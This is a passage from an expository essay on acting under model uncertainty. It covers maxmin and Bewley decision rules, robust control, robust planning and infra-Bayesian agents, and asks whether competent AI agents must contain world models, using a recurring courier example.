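A credal set can represent this kind of partial knowledge with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The credal set for the urn contains every distribution that gives red a probability of 1/3, black a probability *x* between 0 and 2/3, and yellow the remaining 2/3 − *x*.

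Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which appeared in a journal in 1989, analyzed a rule for choosing with such a set. The agent works out the expected value of each action under every distribution *P* in the set *C*, and judges the action by the lowest result:

*J*(*a*) = min over *P* in *C* of *E*ₚ[*u*(*a*)].

The bet on red is worth $33.33 under every distribution, while the bet on black could be worth nothing, so the agent prefers red. In the second choice, "black or yellow" is always worth $66.67, while "red or yellow" could be worth as little as $33.33, so the agent prefers "black or yellow". The rule therefore reproduces both common choices. Gilboa and Schmeidler explain that the person has too little information to form a single prior, and guards against the uncertainty by judging each bet under the prior least favorable to it.

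They also proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if using this rule with some credal set. One condition, uncertainty aversion, is that people never object to hedging. Suppose someone is indifferent between betting on black and betting on yellow. If they toss a fair coin to choose between them, their chance of winning is ½*x* + ½(2/3 − *x*) = 1/3, whatever is in the urn. The coin toss removes the ambiguity, and the condition allows them to prefer it for that reason. Another condition replaces Savage's sure-thing principle with a weaker requirement, that a person who prefers one action to another should still prefer it when both are mixed in the same proportion with the same certain outcome.

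Suppose the courier thinks that the chance of the ice holding could be anything from 0.1 to 0.95. The lowest expected value is 40 for the bridge, 36 for testing and −80 for crossing, so the courier takes the bridge. Evidence can now change this choice. If the courier sees other people cross and raises the bottom of the range to 0.2, the lowest expected value of testing becomes 42, and the courier tests the ice. The courier would cross only if the bottom of the range were above 13/14.

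The economist Truman Bewley proposed another way to use a credal set in a paper first circulated in 1986 (Bewley (2002), *Knightian decision theory. Part I*). His agent prefers one action to another only if the first has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. When the ranking depends on the distribution, the agent has no preference. Bewley also assumes inertia, meaning that the agent abandons an existing plan only for something it prefers. He argues that inertia is compatible with rationality but does not claim that rationality requires it.

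No action is best across the whole range from 0.1 to 0.95. The bridge is best at 0.1, testing at 0.5 and crossing at 0.95. The courier therefore keeps to the route they had already planned, even if that was the route over the ice, whose expected value could be as low as −80. Staying on the bank is the default only if that was the plan, and if staying had a value of 0, the courier would prefer the bridge to it under every distribution. If the range narrows to between 0.2 and 0.9, testing is better than both other routes at every value, so the courier tests the ice whatever the earlier plan was.

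Bewley thought his theory explained why people who disagree seldom bet with each other. If two people have precise but different credences, some bet looks favorable to both. Bewley's agents bet only if the lowest probability one gives an event is above the highest the other gives it. Inertia also keeps them from paying to switch from one option to another and back, as people with incomplete preferences might if they chose haphazardly.

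Of these agents, Bewley's come closest to suspending judgment, because they decline to rank options when the models conflict. They rely instead on existing plans, much as Sextus fell back on custom when arguments seemed equally strong, though nothing suggests that Bewley had him in mind. In both cases, the old habit may be a bad one. Manski describes a similar practice in medicine, where researchers test a new treatment against the standard one and recommend keeping the standard one unless the result is statistically significant. The standard treatment can therefore be kept merely because it came first.

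*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) combines the two rules. Gilboa and colleagues call a choice objectively rational if the agent can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others can't convince the agent that it is wrong. Bewley's test describes the first kind. But people have to choose even when they have no convincing case for any option. A very cautious agent will then prefer a certain result to an uncertain one unless there is a convincing case for the uncertain one. Gilboa and colleagues prove that, given their other conditions, this amounts to ranking actions by their lowest expected value. Suppose the courier favors the bridge, a colleague favors testing, and neither can convince the other. Under this account, the courier takes the bridge out of caution, without having concluded that the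 ice is weak.

### When every model may be wrong

A credal set can still leave out the true model. Statisticians call this misspecification. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted a remedy from control engineering, where designers must keep machines stable while knowing only roughly how they behave. In *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004), the agent has one working model and fears that the data come from a somewhat distorted version of it.

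Suppose the agent has a reference model *q*. It imagines an opponent who can replace *q* with another model *p* to make the agent's action turn out badly, but who pays a price for moving away from *q*. The agent values each action at

*V*(*a*) = minₚ { *E*ₚ[*u*(*a*)] + λ*R*(*p*‖*q*) }.

Here *R* is the relative entropy, the average of log(*p*/*q*) when *p* is the true model. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. The positive number λ sets the opponent's penalty for moving away from the reference model. A high λ keeps the opponent close to the reference model, so the agent nearly trusts that model, while a low λ makes the agent guard against large errors.

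Suppose the courier's reference model gives the ice a 0.95 chance of holding, and λ is 100. Under this model, crossing has an expected value of 90. The opponent's best move against crossing is to raise the chance of the ice breaking from 0.05 to 0.28, which lowers the expected value to 44. Adding the opponent's penalty for this move, about 28, gives crossing a value of about 72. The same calculation gives testing a value of about 86, so the courier tests the ice. If λ is 1,000, crossing is worth 89 and testing about 87, so the courier crosses. If λ is 3, testing is worth only 39 and the courier takes the bridge. The same reference model can therefore lead to any of the three actions, depending on how much the courier distrusts it.

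Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, extend this to an agent with several reference models, all of which may be wrong. They call these the structured models, because each has some scientific or practical motivation, and write *Q* for the set of them. The other models, which they call unstructured, are there only to show how badly things could go if the structured ones fail. In the version that uses relative entropy, the agent values an action at

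*V*(*a*) = minₚ { *E*ₚ[*u*(*a*)] + λ min over *q* in *Q* of *R*(*p*‖*q*) }.

The penalty now depends on the distance from *p* to the nearest structured model. Equivalently, one can apply Hansen and Sargent's calculation to each structured model and keep the lowest value. As λ increases without limit, the agent stops worrying about models outside *Q*, and the criterion becomes the lowest expected value over the structured models.

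For example, a fisherman tells the courier that the chance of the ice holding is 0.2, and the weather service puts it at 0.95. If the courier considers only these two models, testing has a lowest expected value of 42, which beats the bridge. But if the courier suspects that both are wrong, without having a third model that deserves belief, and sets λ to 100, the value of testing falls to 39.5 and the bridge is better. Cerreia-Vioglio told Barbara Orlando in *When Models Are Wrong* that nobody would use the unstructured models to forecast economic growth or interest rates, but that they help people see how sensitive a decision is to hidden errors.

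The criterion protects the courier against wrong probabilities for outcomes they have thought of, but not against outcomes they have left out. With relative entropy, the penalty is infinite for any model that allows something the structured models rule out completely. If the fisherman and the weather service both take for granted that the bridge is open, no choice of λ will lead the courier to consider that it might be closed.

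### Planning without an agreed forecast

The people involved in a long-range plan often disagree about which models to consider. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed a method for this situation, called robust decision making, at RAND, an American policy research organization. They described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts start with a proposed plan rather than a forecast. They run the plan through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, varying the assumptions, and look for the conditions in which it does badly. They then change the plan to deal with those conditions and run it again.

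The analysts often judge a plan by its regret. Lecture slides from TU Delft (2010) report that RAND's policy analysts use Savage's regret criterion a lot, and recommend it to elected officials who may have to justify their decisions later.

The courier could use the method to look for weaknesses in the plan of testing the ice. So far we have assumed that the test is always right. Suppose instead that it passes weak ice as sound with probability *e*, and the courier then falls in and ends up with −110. When the ice is weak, testing is then worth 30 − 140*e* on average, and its regret is 10 + 140*e*. The largest regret for the bridge is 60, so testing remains the better choice by this measure until *e* exceeds 5/14, or about 0.36. The courier therefore only needs to know whether the test misses more than about a third of weak ice.

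In the 2000s, RAND researchers used robust decision making with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing region east of Los Angeles. The agency's long-term plan relied on recycling more water and drawing more from underground. The researchers tested the plan against many combinations of assumptions about the climate, imported water, demand and costs. They found that it did badly mainly when the region became much drier, climate change cut the supply of imported water, and less rain soaked into the ground, all at the same time. They then compared ways of strengthening the plan, such as using water more efficiently from the start and watching for signs that the agency needed to do more.

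The agency's managers had to judge whether a dry future with less imported water was likely enough to be worth paying to prepare for. They didn't have to agree on a probability for each future climate, which would have been much more demanding, and they made their judgment after seeing which conditions mattered. The case shows that an organization can plan this way, but not that the resulting plan is better than one built on a good forecast, since the agency will experience only one future.

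### AI agents that plan for the worst case

Engineers often describe an AI agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, a reward for each action, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. In a robust Markov decision process, the agent has a set of possible transition probabilities and plans for the least favorable. In the standard version, the value of a state *s* is

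*V*(*s*) = maxₐ min over *P* in *U*(*s*, *a*) of { *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *P*(*s*′)*V*(*s*′) }.

*U*(*s*, *a*) is the set of transition probabilities the agent considers possible after taking action *a* in state *s*, *r* is the immediate reward, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent assumes the worst about where each action will lead, both now and at every later step. It can solve the equation by guessing the value of each state and updating the guesses until they settle.

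The calculation is manageable because the agent looks for the worst case separately for each state and action, but this can make the agent too pessimistic. Suppose that on cold days the ice is strong but the hill road beyond it is slippery, and on mild days the ice is weak but the road is clear. The ice and the road are never both dangerous on the same day, but an agent that treats them separately will plan for weak ice and a slippery road on the same trip.

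Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel began publishing a more ambitious framework, infra-Bayesianism, in 2020. An ordinary Bayesian agent has a prior over complete models of its environment, and the usual guarantees that it will learn to act well assume that one of those models is true. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues point out in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) that this assumption is implausible for an agent in the real world. The world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complicated, so no model the agent could compute would describe all of it.

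An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. The courier might know that the ice always holds after three nights of hard frost, but have no idea what happens otherwise. The hypothesis is then the set of all models that agree with this rule. It is correct as long as the true model is somewhere in the set, and the courier never has to identify that model.

The agent can also combine hypotheses with or without weights. Suppose one hypothesis puts the chance of the ice holding between 0.1 and 0.3, and another between 0.9 and 0.95. If the courier gives each a weight of one half, the lowest combined chance is ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.5. Testing is then worth at least 60, so the courier tests the ice. If the courier has no grounds for weights, the lowest chance is 0.1 and testing may be worth only 36, so the courier takes the bridge. Infra-Bayesianism therefore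 lets an agent use credences when it has grounds for them and guard against the worst case otherwise.

Formally, a hypothesis is a set of evaluators. Each evaluator consists of a probability distribution μ over possible histories, a scale *c* and an offset *b*. If *f* gives the total reward for each history, the evaluator's value for *f* is *c* × *E*μ[*f*] + *b*. The agent picks the policy whose lowest value across the evaluators in the set is highest. If every scale is 1 and every offset is 0, this is Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule.

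The offsets are meant to keep the agent from abandoning its own plans as it learns. Ellsberg's urn shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent has chosen "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", and then learns that the ball is not yellow, so the choice is now between black and red. If it updates each distribution in its credal set by Bayes' rule, the chance of red could be anything from 1/3 to 1, and the chance of black anything from 0 to 2/3. Judging by the worst case, the agent now prefers red and wants to swap its bet. It could have predicted this before the draw, when it firmly preferred its original bet.

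After an observation, an infra-Bayesian agent restricts each evaluator to the histories that are still possible. It also adds to the offset the evaluator's expected reward from the histories that the observation has ruled out. The new offset is *b* + *c* × *E*μ[(1 − *L*)*g*], where *L* is 1 for histories consistent with the observation and 0 for the rest, and *g* is the reward the agent would have received. The agent then rescales all the values together, which does not affect their order.

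Either bet would have paid $100 if a yellow ball had been drawn, so an evaluator that gives black a chance of *x* gets an offset of 100(2/3 − *x*). The bet that now depends on black is worth 100*x* + 100(2/3 − *x*), or $66.67, whatever *x* is. The bet that depends on red is worth 33.33 + 100(2/3 − *x*), which could be as low as $33.33, so the agent keeps its original bet. When each hypothesis has only one relevant evaluator and the agent has weights for all its hypotheses, the method reduces to Bayes' rule.

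This consistency makes an agent's choice depend on a possibility it has ruled out. Suppose another agent faced the first of Ellsberg's choices, in which yellow pays nothing. On learning that the ball is not yellow, that agent prefers red. The two agents have the same evidence and face the same bets, but they choose differently because of what yellow would have paid. Many people would say that this should no longer matter. A defender can answer that each agent is carrying out the plan that looked best before the draw, as it would if it had promised to.

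Aryal and colleagues built the first working agent of this kind for simple problems, and in their tests it had lower worst-case regret than ordinary learning agents.

### How to choose the set

An agent that follows any of these rules doesn't need a belief about which model is true, but it has to decide which models to consider. The courier's choice often depends on this decision. A courier who goes by the lowest expected value takes the bridge if the range is 0.1 to 0.95, but tests the ice if it is 0.2 to 0.9. Someone who disagrees with the route can reasonably ask why the range stops at 0.1.

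Gilboa and colleagues let the agent act on only some of the distributions that the evidence can't rule out, because guarding against all of them may be excessive. But then the agent needs a reason for leaving the others out. Hansen and Sargent's agent makes a similar decision when it picks a reference model and a value for λ.

Including every possible model does not solve the problem. Suppose the courier adds the possibility that both the ice and the bridge will give way. Walking straight onto the ice and taking the bridge now both have a worst payoff of −100, so maximin no longer gives the courier a reason to prefer the bridge. Testing the ice first has a worst payoff of −110, since the courier would find the ice weak and then fall from the bridge. *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* (Hansen and Marinacci, 2016) makes the general point that people who allow for too many ways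 in which a model could be wrong may have little of value to say about the decision.

Evidence can help narrow the set. Hansen and Sargent suggest setting λ according to how easily the available data would distinguish the feared model from the reference model. When λ was 100, the courier guarded against a model in which the ice breaks with probability 0.28. Suppose the ice held in all twenty recorded crossings under similar conditions. If the crossings were independent, the probability of this record is 0.72²⁰, or about 0.001, under the feared model and 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, under the reference model. A courier with these records has good reason to choose a higher λ.

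However, the records can't rule out a model in which the ice breaks tomorrow, just as past crossings couldn't rule out the theory that the bridge would collapse after noon. If the courier includes this model, no record of past crossings will make the ice look safe in the worst case. If the courier excludes it, they are assuming that tomorrow's ice will behave like the ice in the records.

This assumption commits the courier to much less than believing a single map or forecast would, and it lets them have no opinion about which of the remaining models is right. But testing is guaranteed to be worth at least 42 only if the chance of the ice holding really is at least 0.2. A skeptical courier could use that minimum chance as a premise without believing it, because weaker ice doesn't strike them as a possibility worth planning for. They would then make the same choice as a courier who believed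 it, but they could not say that the choice was safe.

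## Does competent action show that an agent believes a world model?

All three replies describe an agent that does well while withholding some kind of belief. A critic can accept that the agent does well but, like Colotes, treat this as evidence that it has beliefs. Philosophers and computer scientists have since formulated mathematically the idea that behavior reveals what an agent believes, although they were not writing about the ancient dispute.

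### Reading credences off choices

In 1926, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring credences by how people would act on their beliefs. He rejected measuring them by strength of feeling, because people often have no feeling at all about the things they are surest of. He illustrated his method with the example of a traveler who is unsure of the way.

Suppose the courier comes to a fork and thinks the left road is probably the right one. A wrong turn would add 20 minutes. Someone who knows the way is standing in a field, and the courier would spend up to 4 minutes going over to ask. If *p* is the courier's credence in the left road, setting off without asking has an expected delay of 20(1 − *p*) minutes. The courier is indifferent between asking and setting off when asking takes 4 minutes, so 20(1 − *p*) = 4 and *p* = 0.8.

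The calculation assumes that the courier cares only about time, but someone who enjoys walking across a field might go further. Ramsey therefore needed to measure desires as well. He began by looking for a claim to which the person gives a credence of one half. Offered a bet that pays a better prize if the claim is true and a worse one if it is false, the person wouldn't mind if the prizes were swapped. Bets on this claim show how much the person values different prizes, and Ramsey could then use those values to measure other credences. Savage's axioms, which Ellsberg's urn put in doubt, lead to a similar result. If a person's choices obey them, only one set of credences and one scale of utility fit those choices, though the scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary.

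Results of this kind are called representation theorems. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* distinguishes measuring people's degrees of belief from justifying the theory of how rational people believe and desire, two problems that decision theorists have tended to conflate. A thermometer measures temperature only if its liquid expands in a known way. Similarly, Ramsey's method gives the courier a credence of 0.8 only if the courier chooses by expected value.

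Other assumptions fit the same choices. In *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2022, first printed in 2000), the philosopher Lyle Zynda points out that a person whose choices fit a set of probabilities can also be described as having degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. For example, we could say that the courier believes in the left road to degree 0.64 and the right road to degree 0.04, and weighs each outcome by the square root of its degree of belief. The square roots are 0.8 and 0.2, so the courier's choices are the same, although the degrees of belief don't add up to 1.

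One could reply that these are two ways of describing the same state of mind, as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two ways of describing a temperature. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* discusses this question and notes that, without an answer, it is unclear what the usual description of someone's credences means. If both do describe the same state, Zynda's example is less damaging than it looks, but it still wouldn't follow that the courier is in that state.

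In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2011, earlier titled *Rejecting Representationalism*), Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg argue that representation theorems cannot tell us what degrees of belief are. Real people often violate the theorems' axioms, so the theorems don't apply to them. Defining a person's credences as whatever numbers best fit their choices would make it uninteresting to learn that people have credences. Easwaran similarly argues in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (2014) that the theorems don't show that the probabilities constructed from someone's preferences are that person's degrees of belief.

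An agent can act as if it believes a world model without believing it, which is easiest to see when the agent has learned nothing. As Richens, Abel and colleagues observe in *General agents contain world models* (2025), it may be possible to fit a world model and a set of desires even to an agent that acts at random. For example, a courier who tosses a coin at every junction chooses like someone who thinks both turnings are equally good, but needs no view about the streets to do so.

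A critic could still say that if the courier's choices fit a credence of 0.8 across hundreds of different bets, the best explanation is that the courier is 80% confident. That inference is reasonable, but it depends on how well other explanations do, and a skeptic would answer that the courier may be acting on appearances. The critic would have a stronger case if success were impossible without a model.

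### Acting without a model

In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that agents could do without models because the world is its own best model. A robot doesn't need an internal map of a room if it can look at the room again whenever it has to act. Brooks built robots from layers of simple behaviors, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, which connected sensors to motors without a central description of the surroundings.

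Engineers also train agents by model-free learning, in which an agent learns which actions tend to succeed without learning to predict their results. A courier could do this by keeping a score for each turning at each junction and raising the scores of the turnings taken on each quick delivery. After enough deliveries, the courier could find the way by picking the turning with the highest score, without any idea where it leads. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that existing model-free agents cope with a wide range of tasks, but they cite growing evidence that such agents learn models implicitly.

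The title of a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby states that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does with a room. The paper's proof establishes much less than this influential slogan, which seems to rule out success without a model. According to Richens and colleagues, Conant and Ashby showed that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes outcomes as predictable as possible must respond to each situation in one fixed way. They then counted this fixed response as a model. But the response can be the same in every situation, so a courier who takes the ring road every day, whatever the weather, would count as a model of the city.

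The proof applies only to regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex", as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. It therefore excludes some good regulators, such as a courier who switches for no reason between two equally good roads but does just as well as one who keeps to the same road.

### A model hidden in the policy

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a result about predictive models. Their agent acts in a Markov decision process with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities. The agent always sees which state it is in, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. In this setting, a world model is a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

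The agent receives goals instead of rewards. The simplest goals are states to reach, either immediately or eventually. Longer goals are ordered sequences of these, and the number of sub-goals is the depth, *n*. Goals can also be joined by "or". The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to a given depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance any policy could have. If the failure rate δ is 0.2, the agent's chance of success is at least 80% of the best possible. The definition doesn't specify how the agent works inside or whether its preferences obey Savage's axioms.

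The proof uses goals that force the agent to commit in advance to one of two outcomes. Suppose the courier gets across a certain bridge on 70% of attempts. Someone asks the courier to attempt the crossing ten times and get across either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. The courier must choose one at the start, say by turning left for "at most" or right for "more than".

If *r* is 6, the chance of getting across more than six times is about 0.65, so a courier who does as well as possible turns right. If *r* is 7, the chance of getting across more than seven times is about 0.38, so the courier turns left. An observer who tries every value of *r* will see the courier switch at 7 and can work out, without seeing the bridge, that each crossing succeeds with a probability of roughly 0.64 to 0.74. More attempts give a narrower range.

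An imperfect courier may switch in the wrong place. With a failure rate of 0.4, the courier could still bet on more than seven crossings, because 0.38 is more than 60% of the 0.62 chance that the other choice offers. This blurs the estimate but does not destroy it. Richens and colleagues prove that if *P* is the true transition probability and *P̂* is the estimate from the agent's policy, then

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

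For *P* = 0.5, δ = 0.2 and *n* = 51, the error is at most √(0.5/40), or about 0.11. With *n* = 501, it is at most about 0.035. For any δ below 1, the error approaches zero as *n* grows, so even an agent that often fails must encode an accurate model if its goals are long enough.

The estimate can be poor for rare events. If an action has a given result one time in a hundred, the error bound for *n* = 51 and δ = 0.2 is about 0.022, more than twice the probability of that result. So a courier can be competent in this sense without having learned that the bridge very occasionally collapses.

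Richens and colleagues tested the idea on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from records of random wandering, and the researchers made them more capable by giving them longer records. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The researchers could still recover the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as *n*, the depth of goals the agents could handle, increased. The result doesn't seem to require near-perfect agents, at least in a small world.

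It does depend on goals that take more than one step. A second theorem concerns agents that pursue only what they can achieve with their very next action. Even if such an agent acts optimally, its policy can't be used to bound the transition probabilities. To get across the river right now, the courier only needs to pick whichever of the bridge and the ferry is more likely to work. The courier would pick the bridge whether the chances were 0.9 for the bridge and 0.8 for the ferry, or 0.2 and 0.1. Brooks's robots, which mostly reacted to what was in front of them, fit this result well.

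The main theorem applies to any agent that succeeds, which makes it powerful but also limits what it shows about the agent's mind. Suppose a courier has no map and has memorized a separate answer for every possible goal. An observer could recover the transition probabilities from this courier's answers as well as from those of a courier with a map. Richens and colleagues say they have shown only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

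They do offer a variant of the theorem that comes closer to what the critic wants. If the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model, the same method recovers that model, even if it is false. But this variant assumes that the agent has a model of its own, which a critic can't assume when arguing with a skeptic.

### Agents that cannot see where they are

The original theorem applies only to agents that can see everything and never act at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, drops both conditions. Randomizing can hide some of what an agent has learned, so the error bound is looser. The failure rate must also be below one half, because an agent allowed to fail half the time could choose between the two options by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing about what it has learned.

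Cifuentes also shows that simpler questions are enough for agents that don't randomize. An observer can ask whether the courier would rather aim to cross the bridge several times in a row or to be turned back once. If the true chance of crossing is 0.7, three crossings have a probability of 0.343, more than the 0.3 chance of being turned back, while four have a probability of 0.24. A courier who accepts three but not four must be acting on a chance between about 0.68 and 0.72, so two well-chosen questions give a good estimate.

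The theorem's extension to partial observability holds even if every place looks the same to the agent. This seems to imply that someone blindfolded in an unfamiliar city would have to know how its streets connect. Cifuentes explains that the goals depend on the agent's actual location, not on what it sees. The best way to achieve them is to choose which outcome to aim for and then wander at random until it has made enough attempts. The agent may succeed without ever finding out, but it has to get the probabilities right to choose well at the start.

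The result changes if the goals concern only what the agent observes. In a world where everything looks the same, no action affects what the agent sees. The best policy then doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody can recover those probabilities from the policy. This matters for a skeptic who goes by appearances. If success means only that the parcels appear to arrive, the courier may need to predict only appearances, not what lies behind them. But a customer wants the parcel to arrive, even if the courier can only go by whether it appears to.

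*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a different account of agents with a partial view, based on bets about what they will observe. Suppose the bridge will look open tomorrow with probability 0.8, and the courier bets the wrong way with probability *w*. The courier then wins with probability 0.8 − 0.6*w*, which falls short of the best possible 0.8 by a fraction 0.75*w*. If this shortfall is at most 0.03, the courier bets the wrong way no more than 4% of the time. An agent that does well on average across many such bets must therefore be sensitive to most of the differences that matter to those bets.

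A bet at even odds shows only which outcome the agent treats as more likely. To find out how likely, Nayebi has the agent choose between a bet on the event and a lottery with a known chance of winning. A courier who prefers the bridge to a lottery with a 0.75 chance of winning, but prefers a lottery with a 0.85 chance to the bridge, is acting on a probability between the two. Ramsey used a similar method to measure what a person thinks. But Nayebi's agent has to win its bets, so the probabilities recovered from its choices must be close to the true ones.

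Nayebi also proves that such an agent needs a memory. Suppose the river looks the same on two mornings, one after a week of frost and the other after a week of thaw. The courier should bet on the ice after the frost and against it after the thaw. A courier whose memory does not distinguish the two weeks will lose one of these bets. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies the same question for agents that are not told which environment they are in and can carry information about it only in memory.

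All these results are limited to what the tasks test. As Nayebi says, no theorem can force an agent to make distinctions that its goals never depend on. The theorems do not apply to a courier who is excellent at delivering parcels but useless at betting on how many of fifty crossings will succeed.

### The doorstop and the detective

Virgo and colleagues define a good regulator as a system that, from some starting points, keeps things in a desired condition indefinitely. They prove that an observer can always interpret such a system as having beliefs about its surroundings and revising them consistently as new information comes in. An observer can therefore ascribe beliefs even to a thermostat that keeps a room between 19°C and 25°C.

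The observer lists combinations of thermostat setting and room temperature from which the room stays within its range permanently. Every combination on the list must lead to another on the list. When the heating is on, the observer takes the thermostat to believe that the room is at one of the temperatures listed with "on". Because every listed combination leads to another, these supposed beliefs stay consistent as the thermostat switches on and off. They are beliefs about which temperatures are possible, and they assign no probabilities.

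A doorstop passes this test too. It has only one state, so the observer must always ascribe the same belief to it, roughly that the door is somewhere it should be. A detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects also passes, but the observer ascribes beliefs to the detective that change to reflect what the detective has found out. Virgo and colleagues conclude that the ascribed model may be trivial, and that it belongs to the observer as much as to the system.

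If beliefs are whatever an observer can ascribe, then even the doorstop has them, so this definition defeats the skeptic too easily. A better standard would require that an agent's internal states depend closely on what happens outside it and affect how it acts, as the detective's do and the doorstop's don't. A skeptical courier would easily meet this standard, because the courier's plans change with the weather and the traffic. But this doesn't refute the skeptics, who never denied that appearances change and that they respond to them.

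### A map of Manhattan

Researchers can also look for models inside AI systems. For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each set of directions included a starting point, a destination and a series of turns such as "north" or "southwest". The transformers never saw a map and learned only to predict the next turn.

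A transformer trained on shortest routes found the shortest path for 97% of new journeys, and nearly all the turns the transformers predicted were legal. But legal moves are weak evidence of a world model. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop disks into seven columns, and a move is legal as long as the column isn't full. If each column holds a thousand disks, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it keeps no record of the board.

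They therefore used a stricter test. Two routes that reach the same corner and have the same destination should allow the same continuations. The transformer trained on the shortest routes usually failed this test, and another transformer, trained on random walks through the city, failed it about half the time. When the researchers tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk transformer's directions, they had to add streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets.

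They also introduced detours by sometimes replacing the transformer's chosen turn with a random legal one. The table shows how often each transformer still produced a valid route.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The transformer trained on the shortest routes was competent only when nothing went wrong. It was like the courier who follows a practiced sequence of turns, except that it had practiced millions of sequences. Transformers trained on the board game Othello differed in the same way. One trained on championship games failed immediately when the researchers forced unusual moves on it, while one trained on artificial games played almost perfectly.

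Vafa and colleagues concluded that even the random-walk transformer was far from recovering the street map. But Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined its internal activity and found that the network had a good map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could detect when the taxi was there with at least 90% accuracy. They could also usually work out which intersection a given turn would lead to.

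To check that the transformer used this map, the researchers changed its internal record of the taxi's position to a different corner next to the destination. In 93% of 200 test cases, the transformer then chose the turn that would have been right from the new corner. When they inserted a random intersection instead, this happened in only 8%. The transformer's mistakes came mainly from losing track of its position on long and unusual journeys, when its records of different intersections interfered with one another. Strengthening the correct record raised its success rate in the hardest detour test from 63% to 72%.

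A person with an accurate map who sometimes misjudges where they are will also give directions that fit no possible city, so the strange map that Vafa and colleagues drew did not show that the transformer lacked a good one. For the transformer trained on the shortest routes, however, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections from its activity, although it did keep track of the direction of its destination. Its near-perfect routes therefore did not prove that it had a good map.

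The same uncertainty arises in physics. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer that accurately predicted planets' orbits. They then trained it further on a small amount of data about the forces on the planets. If it had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should have learned to predict these forces easily, but its predictions implied nonsensical laws that varied with the data.

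Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that changes to the design and training could fix this. When their transformer had access to a long stretch of an orbit, it fitted an ellipse and continued the curve, as Kepler might have. When it had only the last few positions, it calculated the forces, as Newton would have. Someone who saw only the predicted orbits would have had trouble telling which method the transformer was using.

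### What the theorems rule out

The theorems rule out broad, long-range competence without any world model. In a stable world, a courier who can succeed at nearly any long task must have a policy that encodes how the city works. This narrows the first of the four ways of suspending judgment, having no model at all. That option remains open to agents that pursue immediate goals or stick to familiar routes, such as the shortest-route transformer when there are no detours.

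Agents that spread their credence over several models can also fail the theorem's standard of competence. Suppose the courier gets across the bridge on 90% of attempts, but has a credence of 0.6 in a map on which the figure is 10%, and the rest in the correct map. Offered a choice between at most 25 successful crossings in 50 attempts and more than 25, the courier will choose "at most 25" and almost certainly lose. The courier has to choose before the first attempt, and so can't learn from the crossings. To meet the standard, the courier must already have settled on roughly the right probabilities, at least for the purpose of choosing. An agent that guards against the worst case over a wide range of models will often fall short too, because it aims for a different kind of success.

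But an agent can have the right probabilities and remain undecided about what produces them. For example, the river may often be high when the bridge is closed. Richens and colleagues note that the transition probabilities generally do not show which of two such simultaneous conditions causes the other. Nayebi shows that they also don't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion. A courier could therefore pass every test while suspending judgment about both questions. Similarly, some ancient doctors predicted the course of a disease from remembered cases and took no position on its hidden causes.

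An agent can also still accept a map without believing it. A courier who only accepts the map and one who believes it may make the same choice for every goal, and an observer would then recover the same model from both. Looking inside them might show that both use the map to choose their turns, as Beckmann and colleagues showed for the transformer, but it would not show whether either had given the assent that the Stoics thought action required. To conclude that an agent believes its model, the critic still needs something like Horwich's premise that relying on a theory for every purpose amounts to believing it, and the theorems do not provide that premise.

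## What suspending judgment costs in practice

An agent might act competently without believing its world model and still do worse than an agent that commits to one. Critics have made this criticism mostly of agents that use a credal set instead of a single credence, because they can calculate what such an agent will choose. They say it will turn down guaranteed profits and even pay to avoid information.

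### Refusing a guaranteed profit

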